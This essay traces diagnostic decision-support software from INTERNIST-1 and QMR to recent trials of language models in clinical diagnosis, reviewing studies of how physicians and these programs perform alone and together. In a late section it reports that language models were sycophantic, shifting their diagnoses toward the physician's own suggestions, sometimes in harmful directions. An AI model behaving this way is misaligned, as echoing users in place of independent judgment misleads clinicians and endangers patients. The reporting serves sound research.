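Another function screened for complications. The physician entered a diagnosis, and the program followed its links to other disorders and collected the findings that would best reveal them. For diabetes, the list included signs of retinal damage, protein in the urine (a sign of kidney damage) and findings of coronary artery disease. The physician did not have to describe a particular patient, so the list could serve as a checklist for anyone with diabetes.

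Van Ginneken adds that physicians could compare diagnoses and ask how to investigate a finding or which questions would rule a disease in or out. QMR could also make up patients and give trainees the findings, from which they had to diagnose the disease.

The 1995 commercial version, which cost $495 and came on three diskettes, kept these functions. In *Software Reviews*, Gaspar and Ebell (1997) described how it worked. A physician could enter up to six findings and click a button for a list of possible diagnoses. Double-clicking any disease in the list opened a box with options for finding its complications, associated disorders, useful tests and questions to ask the patient.

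### The consultant that remained

The third level analysed a whole case, as INTERNIST-1 had done. In the 1995 version the physician entered between 6 and 200 findings, each marked present or absent, and the program proposed diagnoses. According to *Testing the Decision Support Tool for Responsible Pain Management*, a later paper on diagnosing headache and facial pain, QMR could also divide the findings into clusters, each explained by a different disease.

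QMR corrected some of INTERNIST-1's faults. Van Ginneken reports that it distinguished causes from predisposing factors and dealt better with findings that depend on one another. Even during a full analysis, the physician could also "keep" a finding that a diagnosis had already explained, so that it could still suggest other diseases. In one case from the 1982 test, INTERNIST-1 had wrongly attributed a patient's low potassium to hepatic encephalopathy and never looked for the real cause. A QMR user who doubted that explanation could keep the low potassium under consideration.

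The early versions of QMR still relied on evoking strengths and frequencies. According to Miller, the frequencies came from reviews of the literature, but the evoking strengths were mainly the judgment of Myers and other senior clinicians. Physicians could choose how to sort a list, but the sorting used numbers assigned in Pittsburgh. They still had to describe the patient in a fixed vocabulary, although QMR made this easier. In Myers's example, a physician could type PAI ABD RUQ, which QMR matched to ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT. By 1995 the program had a search function that rarely failed to find a term, according to Gaspar and Ebell's review.

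Miller and Masarie listed this expert consultant as one of QMR's three levels only a year before they announced the demise of the Greek Oracle model, so the change was smaller than the word "demise" suggests.

### One case in both programs

Case 30-1969, the woman with jaundice, fluid in the abdomen and a tremor, shows how each program divided the work with the physician. The INTERNIST-1 session is on record, but the QMR session below is a reconstruction based on the program's functions and the 1982 profile of alcoholic hepatitis.

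After the user entered the findings, INTERNIST-1 selected the liver to analyze first, diagnosed chronic active hepatitis, and then moved on to the fluid and the tremor.

With QMR, the physician might suspect alcoholic hepatitis and not believe the patient's denial of heavy drinking. The physician enters the same findings and asks for a critique. It shows that alcoholic hepatitis explains 17 of the patient's 50 findings, including the jaundice, the enlarged liver and the spider angiomata. Chronic alcoholism and fever, which most patients with the disease have, are absent. The findings not yet mentioned include recent drinking, tenderness under the right ribs and several biopsy results.

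The 17 explained findings might reassure the physician, who has already discounted the missing history of alcoholism. But the physician could also compare alcoholic hepatitis with chronic active hepatitis, and would find a strong argument for the latter. In the 1981 session, chronic active hepatitis explained the same 17 findings and seven more: an enlarged spleen, an irregular liver scan and five abnormal results involving antibodies. INTERNIST-1 made this comparison automatically, whereas the QMR user would have to think of it.

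After settling on a diagnosis, the physician could screen for its complications. Hepatic encephalopathy should appear in this screen because it is linked to the hepatitis. INTERNIST-1 had pursued this complication without a request from the physician.

| Decision | INTERNIST-1 | QMR, first two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Which findings to enter at the start | Physician | Physician |
| Which problem to work on first | Program | Physician |
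| Which diseases to consider | Program | Physician, or program if asked for a list |
| Which two diseases to compare | Program | Physician |
| What to ask or test next | Program | Physician, with suggestions from the program |
| When the evidence is sufficient | Program | Physician |
| Whether to look for complications | Program | Physician |
| How strongly a finding suggests a disease | Knowledge base | Knowledge base |

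At QMR's third level, the program again did part of this work by selecting the diseases and grouping the findings. But the physician could use the other functions to examine its suggestions before accepting any.

### What steering costs

A physician who steers the program has to know what to ask it. In the reconstructed session, a physician who never thought of chronic active hepatitis could not compare it with anything. The physician might have found it through the Relationships function, but only after selecting a few of the patient's 50 findings. Jaundice and spider angiomata would lead to the liver, while sharp chest pain and arthritis might lead somewhere else. INTERNIST-1 also sometimes began with the wrong problem, but it moved on to the others by itself.

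Physicians also had to know which questions QMR could answer. When the team demonstrated the program, Miller found that physicians expected functions it lacked and had not imagined some of the functions it had.

Van Ginneken noted that a physician who feels sure of a diagnosis may not consult a program at all. One who did consult QMR might ask only for a critique of a favoured diagnosis. The critique listed absent findings, which could reveal a mistake, but the next steps it suggested were meant to confirm the diagnosis the physician had named. A physician who read it mainly for support could become more certain of a wrong diagnosis.

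The list of 135 possibilities could remind the busy practitioners Myers had wanted to help better than a single verdict could, because it included diseases they might not have considered. But they would have to open the program first and then read far enough down the list to see those diseases.

Gaspar and Ebell's review suggests that family doctors had little reason to use QMR. The reviewer found few opportunities to use it in several weeks of testing and rated it "marginal to good". Most of the diseases on its lists were "quite esoteric", and the reviewer had never seen the vast majority of them in 14 years of practice. Some common gynecological, skin and muscle or joint problems were missing. This is only one reviewer's experience, but van Ginneken offers a reason to expect the same elsewhere. General practitioners give great weight to how common a disease is, while specialists look more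 for the closest match to a pattern. A ranking that helps a hospital specialist may therefore give a family doctor a long list of rare diseases to discount.

QMR's users also had to notice what the program left out. The reviewer looked up infectious mononucleosis and found that its list of complications omitted rupture of the spleen, which is rare but can be fatal. Because a list with one item missing looks complete, only a doctor who already knew about the danger would have noticed the omission.

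## Studies of physicians using Quick Medical Reference

QMR's value depended partly on its users, because a physician steering the program could ask better or worse questions than INTERNIST-1 selected automatically. None of the main studies compared the two programs directly. Some researchers tested QMR on written cases, much as the developers had tested INTERNIST-1 in 1982, while others measured how physicians' diagnoses changed when they used QMR.

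Miller calls a study "in vitro" if its cases or its setting are artificial, and "in vivo" if clinicians use the program while caring for patients. Most research on QMR was in vitro. In vitro studies come first because they don't expose anyone to a program that might be dangerous. But only an in vivo study can show whether the program is too clumsy for a busy clinician, or whether its advice is too poor to be worth the time.

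### Observation at Pittsburgh

One exception came from the developers' own hospital, where Richard Bankowitz and colleagues, including Miller, ran a diagnostic consultation service with QMR. They published an evaluation of the service in 1989. In a companion study of doctors training in internal medicine, they collected lists of possible diagnoses before and after QMR was used, and included a questionnaire about the service's educational value.

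This kind of comparison shows whether doctors changed their minds, but not why. A doctor who returns to a case may think of something new without any help, and in a hospital more test results may have arrived in the meantime. The evaluators were also assessing their own program.

A consultation service also differs from a program that physicians run themselves. The physician brings a case to the service and receives advice, much as in the "Greek Oracle" model that Miller and Masarie declared dead a year later. Even a favourable result would therefore have been weak evidence for letting physicians direct the program.

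Bankowitz, Blumenfeld and Miller had studied a more basic difficulty in 1987, the variation among users entering the same printed case history. QMR had thousands of terms for findings, so two careful readers could choose different ones or disagree about which details to leave out. The program would then analyse different findings for the same patient. Printed cases probably understate the problem, because at the bedside physicians also differ in what they ask and notice.

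### Tests of the program on cases

In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues tested four leading diagnostic programs, including QMR, on a set of difficult cases. Cahan and Cimino (2017), in *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, summarise the results as ranges across the four:

| Measure | Range across the four programs |
|---|---|
| Cases with the correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 52–71% |
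| Average share of suggestions that experts thought reasonable | 19–37% |
| Cases whose correct diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base | 9–27% |

The programs often listed the right disease, but physicians had to find it among mostly unreasonable suggestions. Cahan and Cimino argue that a physician who ordered tests for everything on such a list would expose the patient to undue risk. A shorter list was easier to use but left out the correct diagnosis more often. QMR included it among its first five suggestions in 35 per cent of the cases.

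Physicians at Foothills Hospital in Calgary got a similar result in 1995–96 with less unusual cases. They reviewed the charts of 1,144 consecutive admissions and selected the 154 patients who were admitted with an undiagnosed illness and later received a definite diagnosis. Two physicians who knew QMR but were not experts in it entered the information that had been available when each patient was referred. Neither knew the final diagnosis.

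QMR listed the correct disease among its first five suggestions in 62 cases (40 per cent) when one physician entered the data and in 56 (36 per cent) when the other did. The difference was not statistically significant, but the two physicians may have succeeded with different patients.

QMR ranked the right disease first in 23 per cent of the cases and included it somewhere on its list in 65 per cent. For a woman of 42 with ten days of fever, nausea and lower abdominal pain, QMR listed more than 200 possibilities and ranked the correct one, an abscess of the ovary and fallopian tube, 156th. A man with diabetes, fever, arthritis and increasing drowsiness had a bacterial infection in the blood and joints, but none of QMR's 85 suggestions was right. A clinician would have recognised at once that he had a serious infection. But QMR correctly ranked thoracic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection,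 first for a man of 75 with a mass in the chest wall.

Gaps in the knowledge base explain only part of the failure rate. QMR covered the correct diagnosis in 137 of the 154 cases, but the two physicians' success rates in those cases were only 45 and 41 per cent. The amount of information entered seems to have mattered more. When another researcher, Caratozzolo, gave QMR all the final findings from 27 published CPCs, the right disease was in the top five in 93 per cent of them. The Calgary physicians had entered only what was known at the start, which is when a doctor usually wants help.

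We can learn little from either the 1994 test or the Calgary one about how well QMR works when a physician guides it. The Calgary physicians entered each case and checked how far down the resulting list the correct diagnosis appeared. They did not go on to compare two diseases, ask for a critique or try again with fewer findings. They were testing the consultation function that QMR kept from INTERNIST-1, and its performance was mediocre.

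### Physicians before and after using QMR

In the largest experiment, physicians ran the program themselves. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein, Wolf and co-workers, 1999) reports a study of 216 people at three universities that had not helped to develop the programs. A third were faculty in internal medicine, a third senior residents and a third fourth-year medical students. Half used QMR and half used ILIAD, a rival program that calculated probabilities.

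After training, each participant worked through nine difficult cases from a pool of 36, all based on real patients. They first wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses without help, then consulted the program and wrote another. One participant's data were lost, which left 1,935 pairs of lists. The table combines both programs. Friedman and colleagues reported the totals and the number of changes, and the other figures are calculated from these.

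| | Correct diagnosis on the second list | Not on the second list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the first list | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Not on the first list | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

The share of lists with the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5 to 45.4 per cent after consultation. Participants added the correct diagnosis to 232 lists and dropped it from 117. They found it after about one in five consultations when they had missed it at the start, and lost it after about one in seven when they already had it.

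QMR did better than ILIAD. Friedman and colleagues also scored the quality of each list and expressed the improvement as an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. QMR's effect size was 0.45 and ILIAD's was 0.20, a statistically significant difference.

Nobody in the experiment reconsidered a case without a program, so a second look alone could account for some of the improvement. It is less likely to account for the difference between the programs, because users of both had one. QMR's advantage could have come from its functions for comparing diseases and refining a diagnosis, although ILIAD also suggested next steps and let users browse its descriptions of diseases. It could also have come from the programs' different medical facts or their different ways of calculating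 rankings.

Students gained more than residents and faculty, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Friedman and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs might be useful in teaching. The result is less encouraging for Myers's hope of helping experienced practitioners.

*Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak, Cobbs and co-workers, 1999) reports a study of the conditions under which QMR helped. The researchers recruited 67 internists, 35 family physicians and six other physicians from across the United States, and 107 of the 108 returned usable data. The physicians used QMR's whole-case analysis on written cases that varied in difficulty and in how well the program could be expected to do.

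The physicians did significantly better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could offer better information. Berner and colleagues concluded that the program had reminded physicians of the correct diagnosis, and that they could use a good suggestion even when it appeared among irrelevant ones. This is the kind of prompting Myers had in mind. But every physician had the program, so the experiment compares good advice with worse advice and cannot show how they would have done with none. Cases that QMR handles well may also be easier for physicians, although the researchers reduced this problem by sorting the cases by difficulty.

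A later experiment examined the program's suggestions more closely. For *Clinician Performance and Prominence of Diagnoses Displayed by a Clinical Diagnostic Decision Support System* (2003), Berner, Maisiak and colleagues gave 70 internal medicine residents two to four hours of training and two months' access to QMR. Each resident then diagnosed four difficult written cases, first alone and then using QMR however they liked. The researchers saved the last screen each resident viewed, and could analyse 272 of the 280 attempts.

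The residents held strongly to their first diagnoses. When they changed their lists, the change was related to whether the correct disease was among the first ten on the screen. Residents who had already thought of the correct disease were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently.

This last result fits the worry that physicians who steer the program will mainly seek support for what they already suspect. The cases may also have differed in difficulty, which would explain part of the pattern, but the program still appears to have been least helpful to the residents who had the most to learn from it.

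### Miller's standard for a fair test

Miller thought that evaluators often asked the wrong question. In his view, they should measure whether a program helps clinicians accomplish more than they could without it, not whether it outperforms them. He reasoned that clinicians, not programs or evaluators, discover, describe and try to solve diagnostic problems. In the move to QMR, he wrote, the "intelligent clinician-user" became the most important component of computer-assisted diagnosis.

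In 2009 Charles Friedman, who had led the experiment with QMR and ILIAD, published a similar idea as a "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics. It holds that a person working in partnership with an information resource does better than the same person without it:

person + resource > person

The theorem works better as a test that each program has to pass than as a mathematical theorem, because nobody can prove it for every program and it is false for a bad one. Taken together, QMR and ILIAD passed this test on average in 1999, but they failed it in the 117 cases where participants dropped a correct diagnosis.

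The standard is reasonable because, if a physician will make the final decision, the patient benefits only from what the physician does with the program's advice. Even an excellent program doesn't help the patient if physicians ignore it, and a program that is worse than any physician can still help by listing a disease the physician forgot. The 1982 test of INTERNIST-1 could not detect either situation because no physician in it saw the program's answers.

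But Miller's standard assumes that a physician will make the diagnosis. It requires measuring how well physicians do with and without the program, not how well the program does alone. Suppose that physicians diagnose 40 per cent of a set of cases alone and 46 per cent with the program, while the program alone diagnoses 60 per cent. The program would pass, and the evaluators would not learn that it does better alone than physicians do with it. Mazoué had argued that people could collect the data and leave the diagnosis to a computer, but no experiment designed to Miller's standard could have shown that he was right.

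In the 2003 experiment with residents, the researchers chose cases in which QMR, used as well as possible, placed the correct disease among its first 20 suggestions. Residents could list up to 20 final diagnoses, and a list counted as correct if the disease appeared anywhere on it. A resident who entered each case perfectly and copied out QMR's first 20 suggestions would therefore have been right every time.

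That is weaker evidence for the program than it seems. The researchers had selected cases that QMR could solve, and few residents would have entered them perfectly. A list of 20 diseases is also not a diagnosis, since somebody must still work out which one the patient has. In the 1990s, leaving out the program's own score probably did little harm, because nobody could have treated patients from lists like those in Calgary. The omission matters more when a program can give a short and usually correct answer. Researchers who later tested language models on diagnosis included the model's own score in their comparisons.

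Friedman's inequality also doesn't account for other sources of help. A program can improve physicians' performance and still be a poor use of their time, since they might gain as much from a colleague or half an hour with a textbook. Cahan and Cimino mention a report that Google searches found the correct diagnosis about as often as the specialised programs.

### Sale and withdrawal

Before anyone planned to sell QMR, the American College of Physicians invited Myers and his team to demonstrate the program at its annual meetings. The demonstrations were so popular that the team could offer a course of three half-days, and physicians who registered received a free copy.

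Miller learned there that a one-hour lecture and demonstration was not enough to turn even highly capable clinicians into what he calls "happy camper" long-term users. They had to type in the entries themselves and work on problems that mattered to them, with an experienced user beside them.

According to Miller, research agencies stop funding a program once the work on it looks like maintenance. QMR needed another source of support, and in 1990 Masarie left to start the company that sold it. First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later. The University of Pittsburgh kept the rights to the program and its knowledge base and licensed them to the company.

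The commercial and research versions were identical in 1990, but Miller writes that their developers worked independently after that. First Databank was marketing the version that Berner and colleagues used in their 2003 experiment, but by 2010 QMR was no longer being sold, according to Miller's history of that year. Since 2014 Miller and his colleagues at Vanderbilt University have been developing a non-commercial successor called AskVanderbilt.

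### Why physicians did not keep using it

Miller hypothesizes that sales faltered because First Databank did not train its customers well enough. Evidence from the physicians' meetings supports this, but the attendees had volunteered for a day and a half of instruction, so they were probably keener than most. Under this explanation, the program itself was not at fault, and Miller had a professional and financial interest in it.

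The best record of what physicians did with QMR when nobody made them use it comes from a general medicine clinic in Oregon. Hersh and Hickam, in *Use of a multi-application computer workstation in a clinical setting* (1994), put a computer in the clinic's workroom for ten months. Forty residents and faculty members obtained passwords, and 31 of them used it. They could choose between four applications:

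| Application | Times started |
|---|---|
| Search of the medical literature | 270 |
| Twelve medical textbooks | 76 |
| QMR | 25 |
| Yearbooks of recent research | 8 |

Forty physicians opened QMR 25 times in ten months, less than once each on average. Most had no general objection to the computer, and only two agreed in a questionnaire at the end that the workstation was too difficult to use. Hersh and Hickam thought QMR was used so little most likely because it took a long time to master and entering patient data was slow.

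The first of these agrees with Miller. Most users had received only ten or fifteen minutes of instruction for the whole workstation, though they could have asked for more. Yet the same instruction was enough for the literature search, where users typed a question in ordinary language. QMR's need for so much training was itself a fault, partly because users had to steer the program and know which function suited which problem. Someone who needs the program only a few times a year may well forget which one to use.

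Training did not solve every problem either. The residents in the 2003 experiment had hours of it and two months to practise, but still stuck to their first diagnoses. Grantome lists a project designed to separate the effects of training from those of the amount of use, among obstetrician-gynecologists who were taking on more primary care. An experiment like that could test Miller's hypothesis in a way that sales figures cannot.

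Other developers preferred to blame data entry. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006) wrote that QMR and similar programs were used infrequently because entering data took considerable effort and motivation. They also pointed out that these programs were separate from the patient's record. Programs that gave reminders about preventive care or advice on prescriptions had been more effective in practice. Most of those were built into the record, so physicians received the advice without typing anything.

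Ramnarayan and colleagues, one of whom worked for the company that made the program, tested Isabel, which removed much of the typing. Doctors described the patient in their own words, and Isabel displayed ten suggestions. Over five months, junior doctors at four English children's units tried to consult it 595 times, or for 8.6 per cent of eligible patients. This is not a low figure, because they were supposed to use Isabel only when they were uncertain. But they read the advice in only 177 cases, largely because of technical problems.

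The researchers analysed 104 cases in detail. Half the consultations took less than 1 minute 38 seconds. In 45 per cent of cases, the doctors' initial plans omitted a diagnosis that an expert panel considered essential, and this fell to 33 per cent after the doctors had read Isabel's suggestions. But Isabel prompted the doctor to consider the patient's eventual diagnosis in only three of the 104 cases.

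Quick entry evidently made it easier for doctors to consult a program during a busy shift, and the consultations made their assessments safer but did not often lead them to the right answer. Outside the trial, more than 15,000 people registered to use Isabel between 2001 and 2003, but only a tenth of them used it more than ten times.

That leaves the possibility that such programs were not useful enough. Suppose that a physician sees one puzzling patient a week and consults QMR each time, and that QMR has the same effect as the two programs together in the 1999 experiment. Over a year, the physician would gain about six correct diagnoses and lose about three, without knowing at the time which were which. Many physicians would see fewer puzzling patients. The physician would hardly notice a net gain of about three diagnoses a year, but would notice the typing every time.

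I find this more persuasive than poor training as the main explanation, though the two are connected.

Better training might have increased the benefit, and quicker data entry would have made the program less time-consuming to use. But the results were so modest that a physician needed unusual patience to keep using it.

### The diagnosis of 1990 in hindsight

The Greek Oracle model was probably not the main obstacle to adoption, although Miller and Masarie had partly blamed it for physicians' lack of interest. QMR let physicians direct the analysis and still was not widely adopted. Slow data entry, separation from the patient's record and an incomplete knowledge base hampered both INTERNIST-1 and QMR.

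This does not prove that Miller and Masarie were wrong about the oracle, because removing one of several obstacles may make no visible difference. QMR's failure to spread is also not evidence in favour of INTERNIST-1, which nobody ever sold and which would have taken longer to use. Cahan and Cimino found that internists in 2017 still made little use of general diagnostic programs of any design, and that only five of the 11 programs in a recent review remained in practical use.

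The findings from the Oregon clinic partly support the 1990 editorial. The application that physicians opened most often was one they controlled completely, by typing a question and choosing what to read. But only 19 per cent of their searches were about diagnosis. They more often asked about treatment or wanted a general review of a topic, and QMR was not built for either purpose.

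## Experiments with physicians and language-model consultants

Miller and his colleagues designed QMR on the premise that the physician is the most important part of the diagnostic process. Miller's standard for evaluating such programs could not test this premise because it left out how well the program did by itself. Researchers who study language models, which are programs trained on text to answer in ordinary language, have often also tested the model alone. In several experiments, the model alone scored higher than the physicians using it.

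### Two trials with the same six cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 with 50 American physicians, about half of them still in specialist training. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time, along with their usual references, while the other half had only the references.

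The cases came from a set of 105 that researchers had prepared for a landmark study of earlier diagnostic programs, almost certainly the 1994 test that included QMR. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing who had written it.

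The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 three times without a participating physician, and its median score was 92 per cent.

The 16-percentage-point gap between GPT-4 and the physicians who used it probably overstates the difference in diagnostic ability. Only 2 of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis, while 15 were for the list of possibilities and the evidence about each. The physicians spent about nine minutes on a case, and a physician who knew the answer but wrote little would have lost points. GPT-4 also benefited from instructions that the research team had refined. The participants wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 had never used a language model or used one less than once a month.

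Some of the same researchers then tried to design a better way for physicians and GPT-4 to work together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same six cases and scoring with 70 physicians, almost all in internal medicine. They customised GPT-4 to compare its own assessment with the physician's, point out where the two disagreed, and criticise both. One group saw the AI's opinion before writing their own. The other wrote their answers first, then pasted them into the program with the case.

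Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent on average, and those who consulted it second scored 82 per cent, compared with a baseline of 75 per cent without AI. The AI alone averaged 90 per cent according to the paper's summary and 87 per cent according to its results section. The physicians with AI scored 2 to 8 points lower than the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

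The baseline came from the answers the second group wrote before seeing the AI's opinion. That group's improvement therefore includes any gain from looking at the case a second time. The experiments with QMR had the same problem.

The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. In the group that consulted the AI second, scores for these parts rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Forming an opinion first helps physicians keep their independence, but in this trial it seems to have made their decisions slightly worse.

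### Published hospital cases

Six cases are a small sample. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a language model that Google had adapted for diagnosis, on 302 CPCs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. INTERNIST-1 had found 58 per cent of the major diagnoses in cases of this kind.

Two physicians read each case, and each first listed possible diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using search engines and medical references, and the other could also use AMIE. The physicians could see the images and tables in the published case, while AMIE had only the main text.

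AMIE on its own included the correct diagnosis among its first ten suggestions in 59 per cent of cases. Physicians who used AMIE did so in 52 per cent of cases, and those who used only search and references did so in 44 per cent. The table shows these results alongside those of the two GPT-4 trials.

| Study | Measure | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
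| Goh and colleagues | Median reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Average reasoning score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87–90% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among first ten | 44% | 52% | 59% |

AMIE helped physicians more than the programs of the 1990s had. In 73 cases, a physician added the correct diagnosis after consulting AMIE, and in 11 cases a physician removed it. Physicians who had initially missed the diagnosis found it about a third of the time, compared with a fifth in the 1999 experiment with QMR and ILIAD. The two experiments used different cases, so the comparison is rough.

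AMIE mostly improved which diseases were on physicians' lists, and had little effect on how they ranked them. Physicians with AMIE put the correct disease first in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for those with search. This fits Pople's view that physicians mainly need help drawing up the list. But AMIE alone put the correct disease first in 29 per cent of cases, so physicians may also need help choosing from the list.

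AI's advantage may be greatest for unusual diseases, which Myers had particularly wanted to help physicians remember. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared a system called PULSE with physicians ranging from residents to senior specialists. The physicians were less accurate on rarer diseases, but PULSE was not.

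### An AI that chooses the questions

In these experiments, the AI received each case in full. INTERNIST-1, by contrast, had to decide what to ask, and a Microsoft study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), gave language models the same task. The study turned 304 CPCs into simulated consultations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs. A physician or an AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

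A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it. If the published case does not include the requested finding, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. In the 1981 session with INTERNIST-1, the user had to answer "N/A" when a requested finding was missing. Nori and colleagues tried a similar reply at first, but found that it revealed which lines of questioning were not leading toward the diagnosis.

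Their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, instructs one language model to play five doctors:

- one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases;
- one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them;
- one argues against the leading diagnosis;
- one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little;
- one checks the others' work for errors.

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. INTERNIST-1 chose its questions on similar principles, but it had no counterpart to the doctor who argues against the leading diagnosis.

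One patient became ill while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's model o3, run without the panel, investigated possible antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain scan and other tests, at an estimated cost of $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO included poisons available in a hospital among the possible causes, and its question about hand sanitiser revealed that the patient had swallowed some. Tests to confirm this brought the total to $795.

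MAI-DxO, running on o3, diagnosed 80 per cent of the cases correctly at an average cost of about $2,400. A more expensive version reached 85.5 per cent. Twenty-one American and British physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed an average of 20 per cent correctly at a cost of $2,963, and the best reached 41 per cent.

The physicians were at a disadvantage because the researchers had forbidden them to look anything up, as the published answers are online. All the physicians were also generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026 deals with the first problem. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22 per cent without references and 36 per cent with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83 per cent.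 Access to references closed less than a quarter of the gap. On more typical cases from an emergency department, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. Microsoft did not test teams of specialists.

The study shows that an AI can now conduct the questioning well, at least in a simulation. But none of the CPC patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so nobody could measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that was not there. The gatekeeper also answered in tidy clinical language, which real patients seldom do. No physician worked with MAI-DxO, so the results do not show whether a physician would have improved or worsened its diagnoses.

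### Physicians who receive wrong advice

An AI that is right in 80 or 90 per cent of cases is still wrong about many patients, and a supervising physician has to catch those errors. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgment or other evidence should overrule it, makes this harder. This bias predates language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI and infectious diseases, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases.

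*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of automation bias in physicians using a language model. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

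Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 85 per cent on average, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the errors did not affect scores on the other cases, the loss in the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

Automation bias may not account for all of this loss. Every physician in the trial had access to an AI, so those given flawed advice also lacked the correct advice the others received. Some may have ignored the errors and done as well as they would have alone. A third group without AI would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled.

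*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment with 560 assessments. In each, an expert judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgment in 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

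The physicians at Stanford had most wanted a program to give its reasons in 1980, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) casts doubt on whether this helps physicians catch errors. Forty-six physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. A citation that supported the model's answer made physicians more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. Physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77 per cent of the time with such a citation and 34 per cent without one, while physicians who had been right rejected wrong advice 35 per cent of the time with one and 92 per cent without.

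These experiments may exaggerate the danger, because researchers choose or create the errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which a statistical analysis could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though physicians could still have followed bad advice about a few patients.

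### Language models that follow the physician

Physicians' answers can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. When they read the transcripts, they suspected that it had not done so, and checked a sample of 58 cases.

The AI's list contained all three of a physician's proposed diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases when it had not seen the physician's answers, and in 48 per cent when it had. Everett and colleagues connect the result with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A physician who asks such a model for a second opinion may partly receive a repetition of their own.

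*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined the same effect more widely, using cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models. The researchers simulated a clinician who shares a list of diagnoses and a plan with the AI. This input improved some of the AI's recommendations and made others worse.

Physicians who steer a language model can therefore change its assessment by revealing what they suspect, a risk that QMR did not carry. A physician who asked QMR about alcoholic hepatitis might have been asking about the wrong disease, but the evoking strengths and frequencies were the same whoever asked. Physicians could reduce this risk by asking for the AI's opinion before revealing their own, but its mistakes would then be more likely to mislead them.

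### The case for giving the oracle another hearing

If an AI scores higher alone than with a physician, physicians who steer it may be making its diagnoses worse. In that case, Miller and Masarie's 1990 judgment against the Greek Oracle model, though right for the programs they knew, is wrong for language models, and patients would do better if the physician supplied the findings and accepted the AI's answer.

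Whether a physician improves on an AI depends on the cases where the two disagree. Suppose that in 100 cases both are right in 65, only the AI is right in 25, only the physician is right in 5, and neither is right in the other 5. The AI alone would score 90 and the physician alone 70. Together they keep the 65, and add the cases in which the physician accepts correct advice or holds out against wrong advice. They do better than the AI only if

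correct diagnoses the physician saves > correct diagnoses the physician rejects

With the acceptance rates from the study of 46 physicians, the pair would score about 78 without supporting citations and 86 with them, both below the AI's score of 90 alone. Even a physician who caught all five of the AI's errors would beat it only by accepting its advice in at least 21 of the 25 cases where it alone was right.

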